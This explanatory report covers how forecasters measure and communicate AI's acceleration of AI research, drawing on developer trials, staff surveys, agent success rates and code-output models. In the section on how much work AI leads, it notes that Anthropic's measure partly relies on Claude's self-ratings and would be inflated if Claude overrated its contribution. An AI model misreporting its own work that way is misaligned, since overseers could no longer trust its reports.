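# Forecasting how much AI speeds up AI research, and how the forecasts are communicated to policymakers

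## What it means to say that AI speeds up AI research

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of building better AI systems. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They expect AI systems to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it.

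AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research. If AI writes most of the code and staff spend the hours they save on checking it, the laboratory produces research no faster than before. Forecasters use figures such as "2x" or "10x" to estimate how much faster AI improves because AI helps to build it. Two forecasters who agree on the facts can give very different figures because they are measuring different things.

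### Where progress in AI comes from

Research staff at an AI company choose ideas to test, write the code to test them, run the experiments, and interpret the results to decide what to test next. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides this work into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring). Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over implementation first, since it is easier to check whether code works than whether an idea was worth testing.

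In the typical month they also describe, one large training run, the process that turns data into a new model, takes up most of the company's computing power, or compute. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. A team with very fast coders would still spend much of that month waiting for runs to finish and deciding what the results meant.

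AI improves through hardware progress and software progress. Hardware progress means more and better chips. Software progress means better algorithms, data, code and training methods, which get more capability out of the same chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats overall capability as the product of the two, so a new training method that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

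Most of the forecasting concerns software because software improvements can speed up research sooner than hardware improvements. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues note, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

The idea that machines might improve machines long predates the companies now attempting it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines". He called the result an intelligence explosion.

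The argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone, and it includes no estimate of how long each round of improvement takes or how large the gain is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the same idea to a much wider range of cases, including those in which people still do almost all the work and those in which the gains soon fade. In his modest early examples, AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. When the process is partial and already under way, forecasters can try to estimate its speed.

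### Four quantities

The *coding speed-up* is how many times more code a person produces per hour of coding with AI help than without it. Companies tend to publish the total amount of code instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, shows that the same total can result from very different hourly speeds. Suppose staff used to spend half of their working time coding. If they now spend a sixth of it coding, they must code 24 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If they now spend five-sixths of it coding, they need to code only a little under five times as fast.

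*Researcher uplift* is how many times more useful research output one researcher produces with AI help than without it. It covers the whole job, including the parts that AI barely affects. The figure depends on whether one counts the work done before AI or the work done with it, as METR (2026) illustrates with an engineer's eight-hour day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes sent for review), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But if the engineer still splits the day evenly, the result is four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, because the extra pull requests are worth something but were not worth writing when each took an hour. The range is wide when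 AI greatly reduces the time a task takes. In METR's example of pull requests that go from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on the old work and 200% on the new.

The *progress multiplier* is the rate of AI progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their version as the number of weeks a company would need to make the software progress it now makes in one week, if no AI from after 2024 were speeding up its research. If the company would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5. Their definition assumes that the company adds little compute in either case. Other writers use the same "x" notation for all AI progress, including hardware, which gives a smaller number for the same facts.

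*Historical acceleration* is the current rate of capability improvement divided by the rate in an earlier period, whatever the cause. For example, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers attribute much of the change to AI help, but that is a separate judgement, because the ratio alone doesn't show what caused the change.

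Confusing researcher output with the overall pace of progress makes compatible estimates seem to conflict. In April 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration due to AI "well short of" a doubling of its overall pace of progress. Three months later, Kwa estimated that AI had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. These estimates can both be right because research also needs compute, which AI help does not increase. Kwa's central formula gives a 2.83-fold increase in researcher output, which Kwa converts into a speed-up of only about 1.77 times for R&D as a whole.

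### One laboratory, several answers

Suppose a laboratory's researchers work 40 hours a week, 20 of them coding, and get an AI system that makes coding ten times faster but helps with nothing else. The coding now takes two hours and the other work still takes 20, so they finish what used to be a week's work in 22 hours. Researcher uplift is 40 divided by 22, or about 1.8.

The researchers now have more ideas ready to test but no more compute for experiments. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* suggests the square root of the labour gain as a reasonable first guess at how much faster software progress becomes under this limit. The labour gain here is 1.8, so the laboratory's progress multiplier for software alone is about 1.35. The same source assumes that software supplies two-fifths of AI progress and hardware three-fifths. AI help has left the hardware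 part unchanged, so the multiplier for all progress is 0.4 × 1.35 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.14, which means that the tenfold speedup in coding has made AI progress 14% faster.

Even if coding were instantaneous, the work that used to fill a week would still take 20 hours. Uplift would be 2, and overall progress would be only about 17% faster.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that researchers keep their old mix of work. When code takes less time to write, people will use more of it, as METR's engineer did. Suppose the researchers keep coding for 20 hours a week and produce ten times as much code. Uplift is then the square root of ten, or about 3.2, under the simplest formula that economists use for combining two inputs, which is also Kwa's starting point.

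| | Old mix of work | Same hours, ten times the code |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed-up | 10 | 10 |
| Researcher uplift | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Progress multiplier, software only | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| Progress multiplier, all progress | 1.14 | 1.3 |

A survey of the same researchers could produce another figure. If asked how long this week's output would have taken without AI, they would correctly answer 220 hours (200 for the code and 20 for the rest), or 5.5 times as long. That figure is accurate for the new work but is a poor guide to how much faster AI is improving.

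The steps are guesses, and the result depends on which guesses are used. *A breakdown of AI capability levels* assumes a mild compute bottleneck and estimates that a threefold gain in labour would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6, where the square-root rule would give 1.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland are more optimistic about what a company could do with abundant coding. They estimate that an AI that speeds up coding about 100 times would speed up progress 5 times, counting software progress only. Nobody in this literature expects progress to speed up as much as coding does, but they disagree about how much of the coding speed-up is lost.

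Cotra, who is at METR but writes here in a personal capacity, works backwards, asking how much researcher uplift AI would have to provide to double overall progress. Software progress would have to run perhaps two to three times as fast, and if labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. So "AI has doubled the pace of progress" is a far stronger claim than "AI has doubled what our researchers get done", though a headline writer could call both "2x".

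Historical acceleration can differ from all of these. Suppose the invented laboratory, with its old mix of work, also starts adding chips twice as fast as before and uses all the new ones for its largest training runs. The hardware part of progress doubles. Overall progress now runs at about 1.74 times its earlier rate, but without AI help it would have run at 1.6 times. The progress multiplier is 1.74 divided by 1.6, or about 1.09. Someone who saw only the trend in the laboratory's models might well attribute the whole speedup to AI.

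### The world nobody observes

A progress multiplier compares the actual world with one in which researchers have no AI help. Nobody can observe that second world, because no company runs a copy of itself without AI. This counterfactual problem affects every estimate of the multiplier, however good the data on the actual world.

Estimating the speedup requires a comparison with a company that has no AI help, and it isn't obvious what that company would have done. It might have hired more engineers or chosen projects that need less code, and its staff might have kept skills that they have since lost. Forecasters who make different assumptions about this are estimating different quantities. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle some of this by stipulation when they rule out newer AI and large additions of compute.

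In principle, an experiment can measure how much AI speeds up individual people by randomly assigning who may use it and comparing the two groups. In practice, it is getting harder to find people willing to work without AI. METR began such a study of software developers in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who decline would gain the most from AI, the study will understate the speedup. A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), dropped the no-AI group and compared people using a newer model with people using an older one. Those with the newer model reached the same result about 1.8 times as fast. This comparison is cleaner, but it doesn't show how much the older model had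 already sped people up compared with having no AI. Even a well-run trial of individuals also leaves out the time a company's researchers spend waiting for the compute they share.

The other common substitute for observing a world without AI help is to compare current progress with past progress, as Anthropic's safety policy does. By Cotra's account, its threshold for dramatic acceleration compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and also requires that AI automation be a plausible cause. Past progress is observable, but using it as the baseline can overstate or understate AI's contribution. If a company has since sped up its purchases of chips, part of the acceleration comes from the additional chips rather than AI help, as in the invented laboratory. But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so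 a company without AI help might now progress more slowly than it did in 2024. Historical acceleration would then understate AI's contribution. Because of this effect, Cotra suggests that after several months of faster progress, Anthropic may need a researcher uplift of about ten just to maintain the doubled pace, though she calls that figure very uncertain.

### Who makes the estimates, and why governments want them

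AI companies hold the best data, and some, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish measures of how far AI has taken over their research. METR runs experiments and has reviewed internal data at Anthropic. It takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models. The AI Futures Project, the group around Kokotajlo and Lifland, builds models that simulate the years ahead and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Forethought, a research organisation, works mostly on the theory of the feedback loop, but its paper *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* draws on interviews with AI researchers. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks trends in compute and capability, and METR's finding about Anthropic rests partly on an internal version of Epoch's index of model capabilities. The largest of the panels that governments support produced the *International AI Safety Report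 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report names AI that speeds up AI research as one way in which progress could "accelerate dramatically" before 2030.

A progress multiplier matters to governments mainly because it affects how long they can wait before acting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while officials who wait for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. If AI progress runs at twice its former rate, a law that takes two years to pass arrives after four years' worth of change at the old pace. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare before any sharp acceleration, since ordinary policymaking could not keep up during one, and they want companies to report standard indicators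 to governments and outside auditors. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, their Associated Press report on METR's review, that officials for now depend largely on what the companies choose to disclose. METR could publish the review's main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to speed up.

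## Measuring how much faster individual researchers work

Researcher uplift is easier to measure than the progress multiplier, because one person can do some tasks with AI and others without it. Evaluators and companies have timed people in randomised trials, asked staff how much AI helps them, and counted the tasks that AI systems finish on their own. Their estimates range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a fourfold gain. Some of that range is explained by how much AI systems improved between early 2025 and late 2026, but the methods also differ in what they measure.

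### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, which publish their code and accept contributions from outsiders. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

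Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that the project needed, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose whether to use it, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's early-2025 models. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported how long each took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

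Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In "x" notation, they thought they were working at 1.25x their speed without AI, but they were working at about 0.84x. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

METR fixed the list of tasks before the coin flips because AI can inflate most other measures of output. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code, code submissions or pull requests and found gains of 14% to 51%, but a developer can write longer code or split a job into smaller pieces without getting more done. Kwa reports that developers in METR's trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed pull request when they could use AI, so counting lines would have made them look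 more productive with AI.

We can infer little about AI companies today from the slowdown. The models are long out of date, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, and the developers knew their code so well that there was less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. They warned that many of these were specific to the setting, and that later models might well speed up the same people. The finding that has held up better is that experienced developers, judging work they had just done, were on average wrong about whether AI had helped at all.

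### When developers will not work without AI

METR tried to update the result with a second trial, which Becker and colleagues had to redesign because so many developers refused to work without AI. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In the raw results, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less (METR, 2026). These are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, and both confidence intervals include no effect.

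METR does not trust these figures, partly because some developers refused to take part and partly because those who took part chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a single task of that kind can hide the whole speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the remaining nine show no speed-up.

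Other problems added noise. Some developers did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some produced work of a different quality when they used AI, for instance with more tests or documentation. Others ran an AI agent (a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself) on one task while they worked on another, and could not say how long either had taken. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers may have been reluctant to take part partly because of the lower pay, and not only because they didn't want to work without AI.

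METR now thinks AI probably speeds up these developers more than it did in early 2025. It considers the raw figures a lower bound but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the acceleration from newer models as "material" and the trial method as no longer reliable. Most developers and tasks stayed in the study, which limits the bias, but the people missing from it are the heaviest users of AI and probably the most similar to AI company staff.

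METR could instead assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join, because half of the participants would have to give up AI completely.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid this difficulty because nobody has to give up AI. They are also cheap, and a company can run one in an afternoon. But respondents must imagine how they would have worked without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial could not do this accurately even for tasks they had just finished.

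Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3x. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, using three versions of the question. One asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

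As with METR's engineer and the extra pull requests, the gain in speed exceeds the gain in value because people take on work they would not have done by hand. In a more extreme example from METR, someone spends four hours of a working week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, that week's output would have taken 3.9 times as long by hand. Yet the website may be worth very little to the project. Kwa has seen METR's own staff do similar things, such as reworking a project's entire statistical method for the sake of one check.

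METR prefers the value figure because it is closer to researcher uplift, though people find it harder to judge. METR had designed two of the value questions to give matching answers and was surprised when they didn't. The same people were answering about the same month, so the gap between 1.4x and 2x comes at least partly from wording.

There are other reasons to think the answers are too high. Seven people claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking this knowledge made them more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or do work that AI helps less. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and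 those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

Respondents also estimated how much AI had raised the value of their work a year earlier, in March 2025, and the median was 1.3x. Developers in METR's first trial expected about the same gain during the same months, but the trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so this doesn't prove that the survey answers were wrong. But it shows that many people can give similar, plausible estimates of a speedup when AI isn't speeding them up.

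One way around the problem is to ask people what they would give up for AI. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence because employers gain most of the value of faster work. OpenAI's question was closer to the choice an employer faces. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median of 101 people would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. Taken literally, and if the alternative is no agents at all, this means that six people with agents are worth ten without, an uplift of about 1.7. That falls within METR's range for value, but both answers are hypothetical. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that they have a reason to answer carefully.

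### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Kwa reports a higher figure from Anthropic, whose staff put the median gain in their output at about 4x in March 2026. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current work would have taken without AI, which is a measure of speed rather than value. If so, and if speed gains exceed value gains by as much at Anthropic as in METR's survey, a 4x gain in speed would correspond to a gain in value of between 1.9x and 2.7x. This rough conversion does not correct for any tendency to overestimate speed.

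The difference between Anthropic and the wider group may well be real. Anthropic's staff use AI heavily and have long practice with it, and METR found that people who use AI more report larger gains. But Anthropic's staff also work for the company that makes the product, which might lead them to overestimate how much it helps them.

Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 drew on surveys of fewer than 20 staff, according to METR. With so few respondents, one person's answer shifts a percentage by more than five points. The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos, used a poll of 130.

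METR made a more formal criticism in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low and cited a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing needed changing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get answers that match reality on average. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the wider argument ignored the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could automate research completely.

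Anthropic was using staff opinion to reassure, so the concern was that staff had understated what AI could do, though a poor survey can also overstate it. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Outsiders would struggle to repeat that judgement because Anthropic's report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

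METR recommends asking about value and using larger samples in future surveys. It also suggests asking managers about the staff they oversee, or asking people who study productivity. Managers have to decide whether AI tools are worth what the company pays for them, and they may be less attached to their own sense of working fast.

### Counting the tasks that AI finishes

AI companies can also measure what their agents do rather than rely on people's opinions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how coding agents perform on tasks given to them by the company's researchers. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

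These averages combine types of task with widely different results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the agents' success rates at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published two months earlier, explains how OpenAI makes such estimates. An AI system reviews records of the agents' work, judges whether each attempt succeeded, and sorts it by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out attempts whose outcome is uncertain, which may raise the success rate, because AI probably does best on tasks with a clear outcome. The September figures also counted tasks on which a researcher had stepped in to help. Over the previous six months,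 researchers had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A success rate is not a speed-up, because people spend time describing the task and checking the result, and a failure may leave them with the whole job still to do. Suppose a researcher hands over ten tasks that would take three hours each by hand, redoes any that fail, and gets nothing useful from the failed attempts. The uplift on those ten tasks then depends heavily on how long the researcher spends instructing and checking the agent:

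| Share of tasks the agent completes | Uplift with half an hour of instructing and checking per task | Uplift with an hour and a half per task |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 46% | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 0.8 |

A 46% success rate makes the researcher noticeably faster if checking the AI's work is quick, but wastes time if checking is slow. Researchers can stop delegating the tasks that waste their time, so success rates on delegated work are hard to interpret.

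As people learn what AI does well, they give it more of that work, so the average success rate can rise even if the agents have not improved. If one delegated task in ten is monitoring a training run and the rest are serving code, OpenAI's success rates for the two tasks give an average of 30%. If four in ten are monitoring, the average is 47%. OpenAI's September data show that monitoring was among the uses that had grown notably since January. The Rundown AI points out that, because the mix of tasks changed, better agents and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the doubling from 23% to 46%.

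The mix of tasks can also shift towards harder work, which would hide improvement in the agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users who gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes some of this effect, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. To separate the effect of better agents from the effect of a different mix of tasks, OpenAI would have to give its old and new agents the same tasks.

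OpenAI also reports that in October its researchers' agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest use at $23,000. These figures measure activity and cost, which also rise when an agent spends all night on a failed approach.

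Changes in staff habits are more persuasive evidence, though they don't show how many times faster people work. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and that one team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments because so few came. Agents seem to be saving time both for the people who need help and for the colleagues who would have given it. The same researchers were less impressed by the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

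### How much of the work AI leads

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that researchers choose to delegate. Anthropic has published a figure meant to cover all of its research and development. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic counts a task if its model Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and weights tasks by the human working time they represent.

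The measure includes work that nobody handed to AI, so researchers cannot raise it just by delegating fewer of the tasks that fail. But it relies partly on Claude's own ratings of the work, so the share would be inflated if Claude overrated its contribution. A change in how readily Claude calls a task complete could also be mistaken for a change in how much work it does.

The figure implies less uplift than its steep rise might suggest. If the 26% took people no time and AI did not speed up the rest, staff would finish the same amount of work in 74% of the time, an uplift of about 1.35. Supervision takes some time, which lowers the uplift. Help with the other 74% raises it, perhaps by a lot, since a researcher who stays in charge of a task can still do it much faster with AI. The 26% also includes any work that staff would not have done without Claude, and the calculation overstates the time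 saved on that work.

### Giving everyone the same task

Tasks that AI makes much faster distort all of these measures. Developers keep these tasks out of a trial, which makes AI look less useful than it is. In a survey about speed, people count the hours the tasks would have taken by hand, even when nobody would have done them that way. Researchers also give these tasks to agents first, which raises the agents' success rate.

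METR's pilot comparing a newer model with an older one avoids this because METR chose the task, so participants could not hold one back. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script, which was used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which gives the 1.8x speed-up.

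But METR gave up some realism for this. An agent can measure a script's speed after every change, so AI is likely to help most with this kind of work, whereas deciding which experiment to run next has no such score. Multiplying METR's 1.8x by the 2x that survey respondents reported in March 2026, when Opus 4.6 was already in use, would not show that researchers now get 3.6 times as much done, because the 1.8x is a measured gain in speed on one well-defined task and the 2x comes from people's guesses about the value of everything they do.

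## From faster coding to faster research

To estimate researcher uplift from a gain on one task, such as the 1.8x in METR's pilot, a forecaster needs to know how much of the job the task takes up and how well it can substitute for other work. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, considers someone who becomes five times as fast at a task that used to take a tenth of their time. If the task is useless without matching amounts of other work, total output rises by 8.7%. If the task can fully replace the other work, the person does only that task and output rises by 400%.

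Economists handle this with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of its inputs. In July 2026 Kwa used two standard production functions to work out what Anthropic's rising code output implies about researcher uplift.

### Two ways to combine code with other work

Suppose that research needs code (C) and other work (N), such as thinking, reading and discussing results. Both are measured relative to their levels before AI, so both start at 1. The Cobb-Douglas function gives research output (Y) as

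Y = C^s × N^(1−s)

where s is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If other work stays the same and code output rises by a factor of M, research output rises by a factor of M^s. When s is a half, doubling the code raises research output by 41%, and doubling it again adds another 41%. More code always helps, but each extra line helps less than the one before. Under this function, researchers who want to get the most research done keep the same split of hours however fast coding becomes.

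The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is more general, because it lets the forecaster choose how easily code can replace other work:

Y = [s × C^ρ + (1−s) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If coding becomes g times as fast, researchers who allocate their time well will produce g^σ times as much code for each unit of other work. When σ is 0, the two are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and the ratio never changes. When σ is large, they are close substitutes, and researchers shift toward whichever has become faster. At σ = 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas.

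### Eight times the code

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The number of lines merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Under these assumptions, a Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

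The assumption that coding takes up half the time is a guess, roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the uplift depends heavily on it. The same formula gives an uplift of 2 if coding takes up a third of the time and 3.5 if it takes up 60%.

The answer depends much less on σ. Outsiders know neither σ nor the coding speed-up g, but the eightfold output ties the two together. For researchers who allocate their time well, the CES function implies

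M = g^σ / [s × g^(σ−1) + (1−s)]

U = [s × g^(σ−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(σ−1))

where U is researcher uplift. One can pick a value of σ, find the g that makes M equal 8, and put both into the second formula. Kwa's results include these:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
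| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At σ = 0.5, research is limited by how much non-coding work staff can do, and the hours they save on coding let them do about 1.7 times as much of it. At σ = 2, code replaces other work so well that staff spend most of the week coding. The overall gain is about the same in both cases, because a large gain per hour on something of limited use is worth about as much as a small gain on something very useful.

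The two effects cancel this closely only because the output multiple, M, is close to 8. Near σ = 1, the estimate's sensitivity to σ is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. If Anthropic's code output reached 30 times its old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2, so the method will become less useful as the trend continues. Even so, Kwa argues that code output is a better starting point than coding speed-up. If we knew only that staff coded eight times as fast, the estimated uplift would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2.

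The eightfold figure also rules out perfect complements, if staff write only the code that their research needs. With perfect complements, every finding takes a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers who used to spend half their time on other work could only double that work, so they would need only twice as much code. Kwa also thinks σ is unlikely to be below 0.5, since staff would then have to code more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17% of their time on it.

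One reader reversed this argument, reasoning that someone already confident that code can't so easily replace thinking could conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing more code than their research needs. The number of lines alone can't show whether they are. Anthropic does report that human review of code became a bottleneck as staff produced more of it, which is one sign that code and other work are complements.

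### Code that adds little research

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa considers several ways in which it could mislead.

AI may write more lines of code than a person would to do the same job. Kwa takes a rough central figure of 1.83 times as many lines from METR's first developer trial. Adjusting for this cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the Cobb-Douglas estimate to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models do not seem much wordier, so most of the later rise must have another cause. But researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it bloat. In the discussion of Kwa's estimate, guesses ranged from 1.25 to 2.5 times as many lines. One suggested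 test was to have AI delete every line it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does, then compare how much is left.

The extra code may also do things barely worth doing, like the small website in METR's example. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call such work "Cadillac tasks" and show that the time it would have taken by hand can overstate its value by an arbitrarily large factor.

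In a possible example from Anthropic's essay, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been worth a lot, but they probably weren't worth four years of an engineer's time.

The CES function partly accounts for this, because extra code loses value quickly when σ is low. Kwa also suggests a minimum value for such code. Most people at METR write it less than 25 times faster with AI. If an hour with AI produces code that would take 25 hours by hand, that code must be worth at least an hour of ordinary hand-written code, or a sensible researcher would not spend the hour on it. Future estimates could use this to set a more cautious lower bound.

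Code can also be valuable without helping research. One reader thought most of Anthropic's new code was for products such as Claude Code, its coding agent, which win customers but do not necessarily help build a better model. Kwa accepts that research would be speeding up less if most of the gains were in other work. Another reader, who builds software with AI agents, said their team could now test ideas much faster but found good ones about as often as before.

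All of these formulas assume that people divide their time to get the most research done, but they may code more because it has become fun. Suppose the ideal split is still half and half, as under Cobb-Douglas, but staff now spend 80% of their time coding. If they produce eight times as much code as before, they are coding only five times as fast, and they do only 40% as much other work. Their uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.4, or about 1.8. With an even split, they would produce only five times as much code as before but get more research done, with an uplift of about 2.2.

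AI probably also helps less with code where mistakes do more harm. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that are poor substitutes for each other, and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on the rest. If researchers used to spend half their coding time on low-stakes code, eightfold output means they now write it about 23 times as fast but write high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. Uplift is then about 2.5. It ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 as the low-stakes share falls from 90% to 30%. Kwa also combines this model with the correction for wordiness, which lowers the range to 1.8–2.1.

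Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. If AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas formula converts that to an uplift of only 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that it doesn't matter who Anthropic counts as a contributor.

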